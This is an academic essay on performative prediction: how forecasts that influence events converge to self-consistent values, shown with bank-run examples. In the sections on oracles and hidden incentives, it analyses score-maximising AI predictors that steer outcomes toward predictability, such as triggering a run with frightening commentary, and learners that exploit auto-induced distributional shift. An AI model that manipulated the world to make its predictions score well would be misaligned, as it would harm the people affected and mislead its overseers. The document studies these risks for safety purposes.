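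Small-step training multiplies the error by 1 − 8η, so it converges if η is below 1/4. With η = 0.1 and a starting forecast of 1, the forecast goes to 0.8, 0.64, 0.528, 0.506 and 0.501. Training converges from any starting forecast when η is below 1/4, because the whole update is then a contraction. With η = 0.3, the forecast overshoots and eventually alternates between about 0.29 and 0.71.

The man in Damascus can also adjust hastily or gradually. If the journey lowers his payoff by 0.1 and he shifts his credence by k times the difference in value between the cities, each round multiplies his distance from equilibrium by 1 − 1.6k. His credence converges if k is below 1.25, the value at which it alternated between 0.1 and 0.775. If he instead becomes certain each round that he will choose whichever city looks better, his credence never converges.

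Adjusting too quickly is less dangerous for a forecaster than for the man, because a forecast can take values between 0 and 1. With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, which uses Death's reliability of nine in ten, full retraining from a forecast of 1 gives 0.1, 0.82, 0.244 and 0.705, and gradually converges to 0.5. A forecaster that retrains fully keeps swinging back and forth like the man only if each change in its forecast moves the real probability by at least as much in the opposite direction.

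### Conditions that guarantee convergence

Perdomo and colleagues proved a convergence theorem in 2020 for models with any number of parameters. It has three conditions:

1. The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it curves upward at a rate of at least γ in every direction.
2. The loss is β-smooth, so its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
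3. The data are ε-sensitive to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, full retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most ρ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three conditions fails.

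For one yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, the theorem's condition is that f is a contraction. The loss (p − y)², where y is 1 or 0, has γ = 2 and β = 2, and the earth mover's distance between two probabilities of the event is their difference, so ρ equals L, the steepest slope of f in either direction. The running example meets the condition with ρ = 0.3. The bank's influence function reaches a slope of about 1.245 near p = 0.53, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem could not apply, because it guarantees a single stable forecast and the bank has three.

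These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The logarithmic score violates the smoothness condition because its slope grows without limit near 0 and 1. Full retraining still converges whenever f is a contraction, because it takes p to f(p) under every strictly proper rule.

Treutlein and Hudson prove a local convergence result for small steps under weaker conditions. The scoring rule must be strictly proper, and G(p), the score of an accurate forecast, must be twice continuously differentiable at p* with G″(p*) > 0. The influence function must be continuously differentiable at p* with f′(p*) < 1. Then, if the learning rate η is small enough and training starts close enough to p*, the forecast converges to p* at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. In general, each round multiplies the error near p* by approximately 1 − ηG″(p*)(1 − f′(p*)),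 so the scoring rule affects how large the steps may be but not which forecasts are stable. The theorem covers f(p) = 2 − 3p at one half, where Perdomo and colleagues' theorem does not apply.

With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues need a stricter condition. Near p*, the influence must be weaker than γ/β, where γ and β are now the smallest and largest curvature of G at p*. The curvature may differ between directions, so the update may not point straight at the real distribution, and a strongly curved rule can turn a small correction in one outcome into a large one in another. For the quadratic score, the curvature is the same in all directions, so γ/β is 1.

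### Stronger influence and several forecasters

Retraining slows down as ρ approaches 1 and can fail at 1. If f(p) = 1 − p, for example, a forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.7 and back again. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. This holds even when ρ exceeds 1 only by an amount proportional to the permitted error, the loss is quadratic and the influence is a straight line. Computer scientists have not found an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems and doubt that one exists. The paper does give an efficient algorithm for cases where the excess over 1 is at most about the fourth power of the permitted error.

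This difficulty comes from having many parameters. For a single event with a continuous f, however steep, one can find a self-consistent forecast by bisection: announce the midpoint of the interval, see whether the real probability is higher or lower, and keep the upper or lower half accordingly. If each comparison is accurate, ten announcements locate a self-consistent forecast to within about a thousandth.

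Farina and Perdomo's paper on minimal deployments generalises this halving to d parameters. Their method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to d × log(1/ε), where ε is now the permitted error, and makes no assumption about the influence. They wanted few deployments because a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day yet release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The method produces a stable mixture of models. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss meets Perdomo and colleagues' conditions, the average of those models is also stable. For example, when f(p) = 1 − p, retraining from 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, and their average, 0.5, is the self-consistent forecast. The number of deployments also doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas full retraining at ρ = 0.99 can need about 230 rounds to reduce the error to a tenth of its initial size.

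*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies the case where only part of the data reacts to the model. If a share α does not react, each round of full retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by (1 − α)ρ instead of ρ. If three quarters of the people behind f(p) = 2 − 3p ignored the forecast, the slope would change from −3 to −0.75, and full retraining would converge. But the part that does not react may drift for other reasons, which would move the stable point.

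*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) treats several agents that retrain at once. It combines their individual sensitivities into a matrix Γ. If the spectral radius of Γ (roughly, the factor by which applying the matrix repeatedly scales an error) is below 1, retraining converges at a geometric rate to a unique stable equilibrium. Agents that would each be stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts p₁ and p₂ of the same run, and its probability is 0.6p₁ + 0.6p₂ − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. If one newspaper kept its forecast fixed, the other's would settle, because a change in that forecast moves the probability by only 0.6 times as much. If both retrain, a change in their common forecast moves the probability by 1.2 times as much, so any departure from the self-consistent value of 0.5 grows.

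### Whether an agent can learn a repelling forecast

Since small-step training always moves away from 0.6, a forecaster would need another way to reach it. One possibility is to learn f and solve for its fixed points. In *FixDT* (short for "fixed-point decision theory"), Demski considers an agent that does this and then chooses among the self-consistent probabilities. He argues, in what he calls a sketch and not a proof, that such an agent can learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones.

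Demski's agent has several hypotheses about f, each with a weight. It announces a probability that their weighted average maps to itself. After seeing whether the event happens, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that assigned the outcome a higher probability than the announced forecast did. Demski allows the true f to be among the hypotheses, which is usually the easiest case for learning.

Suppose the only rival hypothesis to f at the bank is h(p) = (p + 0.9)/2, which moves every forecast halfway to 0.9. If f and h have equal weight, 0.9 is the only probability that their average leaves unchanged. The agent announces 0.9, and both hypotheses then give a probability of 0.9. Outcomes therefore never shift the weights, and the agent never discovers that 0.1 would also have been an accurate forecast.

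If h has a weight of only 0.1, the average also leaves a forecast of about 0.19 unchanged. When the agent announces 0.19, the probability of a run is 0.151, as f predicts, whereas h predicts 0.545. So h loses weight, and the announcement falls toward 0.1. Rough hypotheses also gain weight near 0.1. When the agent announces 0.12, the probability of a run is 0.109, which favours the hypothesis that it is always 0.1. Near 0.6, the same kind of hypothesis loses weight. When the agent announces 0.62, the probability is 0.624, so a hypothesis that moves the forecast back toward 0.6 does worse than one that moves it further away.

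Demski considers this a serious limit because the repelling points may be the good ones. He imagines a news network that reports forecasts of bank runs and finds about 5 per cent more runs each week than it forecast. Each honest correction raises the forecasts, moving them away from a world with few runs even though that world is self-consistent. The executives tell reporters to cut every forecast by 10 per cent. Demski objects that the figures would no longer be probabilities, and that viewers who noticed would add the 10 per cent back.

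One commenter doubted that an agent's failure to discover repelling points is a real problem, since the agent will also never discover the benefits of a bizarre act it sees no reason to try. The commenter also argued that repelling points aren't hard to find. If the agent's usual corrections push its probabilities outward all around some region, there must be a repelling point inside, and the agent can approach it by reversing those corrections.

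Demski accepted the comparison with the handstand, but replied that an agent restricted to announcing self-consistent forecasts can't confirm a fixed point that it doesn't already believe in. He also doubted that anyone could profit from knowing where a repelling point is. Hypotheses in his scheme are like traders with money at stake. A trader who knows roughly where an attracting point is earns money on average, whereas one who holds the price at a repelling point breaks even on average and eventually goes broke.

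The reader then argued that if the agent does announce the repelling point, any hypothesis that denies it is a fixed point predicts the wrong probability and loses weight. The bank example supports this if the true f is among the hypotheses. With a weight of 0.1 on h, the average of f and h has a third fixed point at about 0.51. If the agent announces that, the real probability is 0.488, which f predicts correctly, while h predicts 0.705. As h loses weight, this fixed point moves up toward 0.6, so an agent that kept choosing it would end at the repelling forecast. But the agent has to begin with nearly the whole function right, and Demski's point still holds for hypotheses that specify only roughly where the repelling point is.

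The reader's search would also work in principle for a newspaper willing to print forecasts it knows are slightly wrong. Reversing the sign of the small-step update makes 0.6 attract and the other two forecasts repel. But the search would be slow, because at 0.62 the real probability differs from the forecast by only 0.0044, and it takes about 12,000 outcomes to tell the two apart by even one standard error.

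A later review of the post extended the argument to an agent that learns over time. The agent observes two systems, each with two possible positions. It controls one system and the other is a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If the controlled system exaggerates the agent's probabilities, pushing them toward certainty, the agent learns from experience which system it controls and can choose that system's position. If it starts out thinking it is equally likely to control either system, it can assign probability 0.68 to a system taking a given position, and that probability rises toward 1 as evidence comes in. If the controlled system instead pulls the probabilities back toward one half, the agent's beliefs have only one fixed point, so it has nothing to choose. The reviewer agreed that only attracting fixed points seem learnable, but did not see what was so bad about an agent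 that confined itself to them.

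## Choosing between several self-consistent forecasts

The bank's influence function has three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three are ratifiable, so we can't use ratifiability to choose between them, though depositors would much rather read 0.1 than 0.9. Game theorists call the same problem equilibrium selection when a game has several Nash equilibria. Four things could determine which forecast a forecaster gives: the starting point and method of training, the score, the forecaster's wider goals, and the decisions of its designer.

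### Starting points

If each update uses the true probability, stop-gradient training moves any forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any forecast above 0.6 to 0.9. A forecaster that starts at 0.5 by default therefore ends at 0.1. If the designer drew the starting forecast uniformly at random between 0 and 1, training would end at 0.1 six times in ten and at 0.9 otherwise, and the probability of a run would average 0.42.

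Oesterheld and colleagues say that the result of such training depends on contingent facts such as the starting point. These facts need not be random. For example, a forecaster that first learned from records of calm years would start with a low forecast, and one that first learned during a banking crisis would start with a high one.

The training method also affects which forecast is reached. Suppose training starts at 0.55, updates on one outcome at a time and has a learning rate of 0.05. A bank run raises the forecast to 0.595, and a second raises it to 0.636, where the average correction pushes it toward 0.9. The chance of two runs in a row is 0.538 × 0.594, or about 32 per cent. The forecast may later cross back, but two newspapers with the same depositors and the same starting forecast could still end up with very different forecasts.

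The outcome of deliberation depends on its starting point in the same way. In the three-box problem, certainty of taking box 1 and even odds between boxes 2 and 3 are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium between them, the agent has credence 19/21 in taking box 1 and divides the rest equally between the other two, so that every box is worth about $9.05 to her. If her credence in box 1 is slightly higher than this, deliberation will lead her to take it, and if it is slightly lower, deliberation will lead her away from it. This third equilibrium corresponds to the forecast of 0.6.

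### What the score favours

An accurate forecast of p scores G(p) = S(p, p), and G is strictly convex for every strictly proper rule. This rules out 0.6 as the best-scoring self-consistent forecast. Since 0.6 is three eighths of 0.1 plus five eighths of 0.9, convexity implies that

G(0.6) < (3/8)G(0.1) + (5/8)G(0.9).

An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so 0.1 or 0.9 must score higher than 0.6. With two outcomes, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is always the lowest or the highest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that a self-consistent forecast never scores best if it is a weighted average of other self-consistent forecasts.

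Convexity doesn't determine whether the lowest or the highest forecast scores best. The quadratic score is symmetric, so 0.1 and 0.9 tie at −0.09, and 0.6 gets −0.24. If the rule adds a bonus of one point whenever there is a run, G(p) becomes p², and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 score 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81. A bonus of one point whenever there is no run reverses the order. Both rules are strictly proper, but a designer who chose between them for convenience would also be choosing whether a run is likely.

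The exponential rule keeps a score-maximising forecaster close to accuracy, but it strongly favours high forecasts. With G(p) = e^(30p), the forecaster announces about 0.94, and the real probability is about 0.92. If the designer reverses the rule to G(p) = e^(30(1 − p)), the forecaster announces about 0.08, and the real probability is about 0.09. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that such a forecaster still has a strong incentive besides honesty, though one compatible with near-honesty.

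The comparison so far has covered only self-consistent forecasts, but a forecaster that simply maximises the quadratic score can announce any probability. In the bank example, it announces that a run is certain, which makes the real probability 0.946 and gives an expected score of −0.054. The best low forecast is 0.03, which makes the probability 0.082 and gives an expected score of about −0.078. The tie between 0.1 and 0.9 therefore doesn't protect depositors. The forecaster predicts a run because an extreme warning brings the probability of a run closer to 1 than an extreme reassurance brings it to 0.

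### What the forecaster wants

A forecaster with goals of its own could use them to choose. In *FixDT*, Demski starts from a familiar feature of stories about magic, which works only for people who believe in it. An agent with an ordinary set of prior probabilities would be stuck, because it would either happen to believe in the magic or not. Demski's agent instead begins with a map from the probabilities it might adopt to the probabilities that would result, which is an influence function covering everything it has beliefs about. It then settles on probabilities under two constraints:

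- The epistemic constraint requires its probabilities to be a fixed point of the map, so that they don't refute themselves.
- The instrumental constraint requires it to choose, among the fixed points, the one with the highest expected utility.

Demski's imaginary news network follows the same policy. It reports bank runs as accurately as it can, and when several reports would be accurate, it publishes the one that leads to the fewest runs. If a run costs depositors 100 million dollars, the self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 have expected costs of 10, 60 and 90 million, so the network announces 0.1. A forecaster owned by someone who had bet against the bank could obey both constraints and announce 0.9, and it would be just as honest.

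Demski hoped that these two constraints could serve as a whole theory of choice. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to the robot's own probability that the motor will run, so that a high probability switches it on and a low one switches it off. The beliefs "on" and "off" are then both self-fulfilling, and by picking the better belief the robot also picks the better action. Demski gave up this hope because it is hard to learn which beliefs are self-fulfilling. The news network has the same problem, since it can choose 0.1 only if it knows that 0.1 would be accurate. A forecaster trained with a stop-gradient doesn't need to know this, because it never compares one self-consistent forecast with another.

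The instrumental constraint resembles Arntzenius's demand that a rational agent be at an equilibrium with the highest utility. Greaves objects with the example of a bank balance. Someone who overestimates her balance will expect a better future than someone whose beliefs are accurate. A rule that ranks states of belief by how good things look to a person in each state therefore seems to require her to believe she has the larger balance.

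Whether the objection succeeds depends on how belief and outcome are connected. A bank balance does not depend on what its owner believes, so its influence function is flat and has only one fixed point, at the probability her evidence supports. Demski's epistemic constraint therefore rules out believing in a larger balance before utility is considered. Arntzenius can also rule it out if he compares only equilibria that share the agent's evidence about the world. If he also let her choose what to believe about matters unconnected with her decision, Greaves would be right.

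Greaves's objection doesn't apply when the belief or forecast influences the outcome. Unlike the person with the imaginary balance, who has no extra money to withdraw, the depositors gain something real when the newspaper prints 0.1 rather than 0.9, because fewer of them withdraw their money and their savings are safe.

The three-box problem lies between these two because the agent's credences are only evidence of what the predictor has done. If she is certain that she will take box 1, she believes the other boxes are empty, and changing her mind won't fill them. By her own causal reckoning, any small move toward boxes 2 and 3 makes things worse. Yet people who settle on boxes 2 and 3 leave with $90. The demand for the best equilibrium therefore depends on the kind of reasoning that favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even though it belongs to a theory built on causal comparisons. Arntzenius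 can answer that his rational agent has the right credences from the outset and never needs to move. But then his rule only specifies which credences it would be good to have, and doesn't help an agent who is already in the wrong equilibrium.

### What a designer can do

A designer is in a better position than the agent with the boxes. In the town where nobody reads the newspaper and depositors study the forecaster itself, the printed figure is only evidence of what depositors will do. The designer's choice of starting point, however, affects what they do, because they observe the training and respond to what it produces. In either town, a designer who starts training below 0.6 brings about the calm outcome.

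This works only if the designer knows the 0.6 figure at least roughly. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the influence function but the person paying for forecasts does not. A bonus when no run occurs requires less knowledge, but it works only on a forecaster that exploits its influence. If the forecaster is trained with a stop-gradient, the bonus drops out of every update.

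We could also change how people respond, so that the bad forecast is no longer self-consistent. In the bank example, suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that depositors ignore the newspaper, in which case the probability of a run is 0.1. The new influence function is 0.96f(p) + 0.004. A forecast of 0.9 now produces a probability of 0.868 and a forecast of 0.75 produces 0.745, so training moves down from both, and 0.1 is the only self-consistent forecast. This small change is enough because the invented function runs very close to the diagonal. Real depositors might require a much larger one.

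*FixDT* applies the same idea to the robot. If the motor runs with the probability that the robot assigns, every probability is self-consistent, as in Greaves's Leap. An engineer could instead make the motor run with a probability halfway between the robot's figure and 1 when running is the better act, so that certainty that it will run is the only fixed point. Demski objects that the motor must then detect which act is better, and a motor that could do this could make the decision itself. The newspaper's designer has a similar problem, since anyone who arranges for only good forecasts to be self-consistent must already know which outcomes are good and how to produce them.

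The remaining option is to restrict where the forecaster is used. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest only relying on a forecaster that reports fixed points when there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

### When nothing is left to choose

Even when only one forecast is self-consistent, it can be a bad one. Suppose the probability of a run is f(p) = 0.2 + (7/9)p when the newspaper announces p. If it announces 0, the probability of a run is 0.2, but the only self-consistent forecast is 0.9, since f(0.9) = 0.9. If the newspaper starts at 0 and fully retrains each round, it next announces 0.2, 0.356, 0.477 and 0.571, and it reaches 0.83 after ten rounds. Each forecast is too low, and correcting it makes a run more likely.

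None of the four ways of choosing helps here. The forecaster reaches 0.9 from every starting point, and with any set of goals, as long as the forecast must satisfy the epistemic constraint. Maximising the quadratic score is worse, because it leads the forecaster to announce 1, which makes the real probability 0.978. The designer could try to change the response, but has no better forecast to aim for.

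Newcomb's problem and the three-box problem are counterparts in decision theory, since the only ratifiable option in each is a poor one. In the three-box problem, Arntzenius's agent can avoid that option by ending undecided between boxes 2 and 3, but a forecaster under a strictly proper rule has no undecided equilibrium.

The newspaper can't appeal to Lewis's defence of two-boxing, because printing 0 would bring the risk down to 20 per cent if readers react to the printed figure. A newspaper that reasoned causally and cared more about preventing runs than about accuracy would print 0. The figure would be wrong by twenty percentage points, and once readers noticed that the newspaper always printed 0, they would stop responding as f describes. The newspaper could also print nothing, but f doesn't describe how depositors respond to no forecast, and they might come to read silence as a warning.

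Stuart Armstrong, who has written about the safety of AI systems that only answer questions ("oracles"), has warned that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. The equation f(p) = p requires only that a forecast match the outcome, however bad that outcome is. If f(p) = 0.02 + 0.98p, announcing 0 would leave only a 2 per cent risk of a run, but the only self-consistent forecast is that a run is certain. Because the slopes in both examples are below 1, full retraining is guaranteed to converge to the bad forecast.

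### Honest without a purpose

Treutlein and Hudson claim that an oracle able to influence the world is better with a stop-gradient, for two reasons. First, with one, the oracle reports its true beliefs, so people have better information to act on. Second, it does not optimise which self-consistent forecast it gives, and they think it is safer not to have a system pursuing a goal that its designers may not share. They expect a stop-gradient to help if there is only one self-consistent forecast and it is safe, or if one chosen at random would probably be safe.

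The claim about beliefs holds once training has settled. Before then, the announcements can be badly wrong. For example, when the newspaper announces 0.356, the real probability becomes 0.477. If the influence function has no fixed point, the forecaster never reaches a figure it can honestly announce.

The claim about purposes doesn't imply that the forecaster will do less harm in a given case. A second bank could have an influence function that mirrors the first bank's, 1 − f(1 − p), so that its self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The table gives the announced probability of a run and then the real one for each method.

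| Method | Original bank | Mirror-image bank |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient training from 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Highest quadratic score | 1, 0.946 | 0, 0.054 |
| Fewest runs among self-consistent forecasts | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |

At the mirror-image bank, the score-maximising forecaster misleads its readers by about five percentage points and nearly eliminates runs, while the honest forecaster settles on a panic. The score-maximiser prevents runs there only because the score rewards predictability and the calm state happens to be more predictable. It will push outcomes toward predictability in every case it can influence, using any other means it has, such as a notice that sways depositors. With a stop-gradient, the forecaster doesn't push outcomes in any chosen direction, so its bad outcomes need not grow with its abilities as the score-maximiser's can.

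Training can make outcomes more predictable without aiming to. Suppose customers follow the crowd, and the probability that a shop sells out of a product is 3p² − 2p³ when the forecast is p. Full retraining sets each new forecast to the probability that the last one produced. Starting from 0.6, the forecast moves to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972, and continues toward 1. None of these updates rewarded making the outcome easier to predict. The forecast rose because customers' response to each forecast pushed the probability above it, and the next forecast matched that higher probability. A forecaster that maximised the quadratic score would also end at 0 or 1.

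Treutlein and Hudson caution that oracles with stop-gradients "may optimize outcomes to find fixed points". Training a single number in small steps only moves it toward the latest outcome, but a more capable system might search for an announcement that will turn out to be accurate. Suppose the newspaper prints a sentence of commentary with its figure, and no figure is self-consistent when the commentary is neutral. If the commentary is soothing, readers ignore the figure and the probability of a run is 0.3. If it is frightening, they withdraw their money whatever the figure is. The system could then accurately announce either 0.3 with the soothing sentence or 1 with the frightening one. A search that stopped at the first accurate announcement might stop at the frightening one, and the system would then cause a run even if its objective didn't favor runs.

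For this reason, Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracles would make predictions only about things they can't influence. A newspaper that followed this advice strictly could print the dates of eclipses, but not the probability of a bank run. Earlier proposals had the same aim, but asked for forecasts of counterfactual worlds in which the forecast has no effect.

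## Which training methods arrive at self-consistent forecasts

Some newspapers will forecast bank runs despite the risk, and few of their engineers will think about stop-gradients when they train the forecaster. The forecast it announces then depends on features of the training method that seem unrelated to influence. In the running example, f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, some common methods lead to the self-consistent forecast of 0.7 and others to the score-maximising forecast of 0.85.

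### The gradient inside or outside the average

Training on one recorded outcome at a time already includes a stop-gradient, because the training program treats the outcome Y (1 for a run, 0 for none) as a constant when it computes the gradient of the score. Treutlein and Hudson attribute this to taking the gradient before averaging over outcomes.

Write S₁(p) for the score of announcing p if the event happens and S₀(p) for the score if it does not. The program finds the slope for whichever outcome occurred, and the average of those slopes is

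f(p)S₁′(p) + (1 − f(p))S₀′(p).

Here the gradient is inside the average, because the program finds slopes first and the averaging comes afterwards. Putting the gradient outside means averaging the scores first, which gives S(p, f(p)), and then finding the slope of the result:

f(p)S₁′(p) + (1 − f(p))S₀′(p) + f′(p)[S₁(p) − S₀(p)].

The gradient of the expected score, ∇E[S(p, Y)], includes a term that the expected gradient, E[∇S(p, Y)], does not, because p also changes the weights f(p) and 1 − f(p).

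At a forecast of 0.7, the slope of the score is 0.6 if there is a run and −1.4 if there isn't. The average slope is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0, so on average training doesn't move the forecast away from 0.7. If we instead take the gradient of the average score, the slope is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and training would raise the forecast.

Averaging over a batch of outcomes before each update reduces the noise but does not restore the missing term. Treutlein and Hudson do not prove that the noisy version converges. They rely on an analogous result that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved for performative prediction in 2020.

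They do prove a result about a "backwards-facing" oracle that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2018, which learns from its average score over the whole past record. If its forecasts converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, then under mild conditions on f and the scoring rule that value is self-consistent. Under the quadratic score, the forecast that best fits the record is the share of past days with a run. A newspaper that printed this share every day would be doing small-step training with ever smaller steps, since the outcome on day t moves the share by only 1/t of the gap between the outcome and the share. The share would approach 0.7 slowly, with the average error falling to about a fifth of its previous size each time the record grew tenfold.

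### Training on the score alone

A training program can also use policy gradient methods from reinforcement learning, which treat the score as a reward without using the formula that produced it. The forecaster draws each announcement at random from a narrow range around a central value, and the program raises that value if announcements above it tend to score higher than those below it.

Suppose the central value is 0.7 and the forecaster sometimes prints 0.68 and sometimes 0.72. The real probabilities are then 0.694 and 0.706, and the expected scores are −0.2126 and −0.2078. Printing 0.72 scores 0.0048 higher over a distance of 0.04, which gives a slope of 0.12, the same as taking the gradient outside the average. The influence term is included again because the score for printing 0.72 reflects how depositors reacted to 0.72. The average update is zero only when the central value reaches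 0.85.

The signal is weak, however. A single outcome changes the score by far more than 0.0048, and it takes about 2,900 announcements of each figure before the difference between their average scores equals one standard error. A forecaster trained this way on a few hundred live events would drift mostly at random.

A program that tries forecasts at random and keeps a table of their average scores, called a Q-function in reinforcement learning, favours the score-maximising forecast for the same reason. If the permitted forecasts are 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, their average scores approach −0.210, −0.205, −0.202, −0.201 and −0.202 respectively, and the program ends up printing 0.85. Other algorithms, such as those Izzo and colleagues published in 2021, estimate the missing term directly and add it to the update.

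Learning from rewards can still leave out the influence term. In decoupled approval, the forecaster prints one figure and is scored on another. The reward doesn't reflect how depositors would have reacted to the unprinted figure, so the update is, on average, the same as the stop-gradient update. Treutlein and Hudson suggest this method for scores that can't be differentiated, such as a reviewer's verdict of good or bad.

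### Selecting forecasters by their results

Even if every forecaster learns with a stop-gradient, whoever chooses its settings may do so by comparing total scores. Suppose a newspaper group gives each of its towns a separate forecaster with a different learning rate. Those with sensible rates settle at 0.7 and average a score of −0.210. One forecaster starts at 0.85 with a learning rate so small that it hardly moves, and it averages −0.201. Its lead after a thousand forecasts is nine points, which is smaller than the typical effect of luck, but after ten thousand it is ninety, and that forecaster will almost certainly have the highest total. The group then adopts a learning rate too small for its forecasters to learn. Treutlein and Hudson point out more generally that a search over learning algorithms, judged by the score accumulated over an episode, favours algorithms that maximise S(p,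 f(p)).

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already produced this effect in small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it did not exist, and they looked for changes in training that make the learner respond to it. They mainly suspected population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate.

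In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss was the squared error. Predicting 0 for both gave the lowest expected error at the current step. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other lost all its randomness at the next step and became easy to predict. The learner could therefore accept an extra error of 0.25 now to reduce its error later. Ordinary gradient training almost never produced this behavior, but population-based training with large populations often did.

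In another test, a learner played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its reward by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next. Training rewarded the learner only for the current round, so it should have learned to defect, and without population-based training it did. With population-based training, many learners cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

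Cooperation appeared even when the program replaced learners after every round, before they could benefit from having cooperated. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperation because of a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, and so is now receiving the reward for it. An evidential decision theorist would recommend cooperating for the same reason.

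To check that a correlation was enough to produce cooperation without selection, they tried a simple Q-learner that explored at random a tenth of the time. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the behaviour persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. In these runs, they started the learner in the state that follows cooperation and gave it an invented memory of having done badly by defecting. Without this start, it always learned to defect.

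Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that another learner gets the benefit of one learner's sacrifice. For the newspaper group, this would mean moving the forecasters between towns, so that each was scored on a run that another's figure had influenced. Swapping nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in both tests. However, with ten learners and replacement after every round, cooperation still occurred up to a fifth of the time.

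It did not help in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who disliked it drifted away. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect. Krueger and colleagues built these changes into the simulation, and their recommender was a tiny network. The experiment supports the claim that selection can strengthen such an effect, but it does not estimate how much this happens on real platforms.

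### Why value learning gives opposite results

A table of values leads the newspaper's forecaster to 0.85, which is not ratifiable. This seems to conflict with the theorem on value-based learners and ratifiable policies in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). A policy here is the set of probabilities with which a learner picks its actions.

One of their examples is a self-driving car whose rewards depend on its policy as well as its action. If the car alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers can't tell how it will drive on a given day, and careful driving looks clearly better. But if the car is always careful and other drivers know it, they cut in front of it, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

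In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking one box, and the other box always holds 5. A learner that almost always takes one box gets about 10 when it does so and about 15 when it occasionally takes both. It comes to estimate a higher reward for two-boxing than for one-boxing, so it takes both boxes more often, and its rewards fall. It ends up taking both boxes for a reward of 5.

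The theorem has two main conditions. First, the learner must come to pick the actions with the highest estimated values. Second, if its policy settles, those estimates must become accurate for that policy. Any policy it settles on then assigns positive probability only to actions that are best under that policy. The accuracy condition usually requires the learner to keep trying every action. A learner that stops exploring too early can stay with one-boxing because its estimate for taking both boxes never becomes accurate.

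Bell and colleagues also show that the learner may not settle at all. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, which a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can never adopt. A learner whose probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates can do better. In an asymmetric version, where being caught in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, such a learner reliably reached the ratifiable policy of going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, provided it reduced its randomness slowly. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which even this kind of learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy, as the bank's forecaster moves away from 0.6.

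The theorem doesn't carry over to the newspaper, because its readers react fully to even a single trial of 0.85. Bell and colleagues note in passing that Newcomb's problem can also take this form. If the predictor foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary one in which each action has its own average reward. A value learner would then take one box.

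The theorem does apply in the town where depositors respond to the forecaster's known habits. A forecaster that usually prints 0.7 does worse there when it tries 0.85, as it did when the typesetter made an error, so it goes back to 0.7. The outcome changes again if the learner assigns values to whole policies instead of single acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Oesterheld, in which such learners reach the option with the highest evidential expected value. The table shows the forecast each method can settle on.

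| Training method | Depositors react to the printed figure | Depositors react to the forecaster's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score on recorded outcomes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Estimated value of each printed figure | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Estimated value of each settled habit | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The middle row agrees with causal decision theory in both towns, because random trials measure the effects of printing a figure while the forecaster's habits stay the same. The bottom row agrees with evidential decision theory.

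### Two kinds of regret

Some learning methods guarantee low regret. Regret is the total amount by which a learner's score falls short of some standard of comparison, and it is low if the average shortfall per round tends to zero. When forecasts influence events, the choice of standard determines which forecasts the learner ends up making.

Treutlein and Hudson compare the forecaster with an expert who sees each printed forecast and knows how the public will respond, but doesn't know the outcome in advance. The expert's own forecast has no effect on the event. When the newspaper prints p, the expert does best by forecasting f(p), and under the quadratic score the newspaper's expected shortfall relative to the expert is (p − f(p))². Low regret in this sense therefore means accurate forecasting. They prove the equivalence for any strictly proper rule, if f and the relevant scores are continuous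 and the variation in the scores is bounded. The forecasts need not converge, since a forecaster at the bank could alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever without regret.

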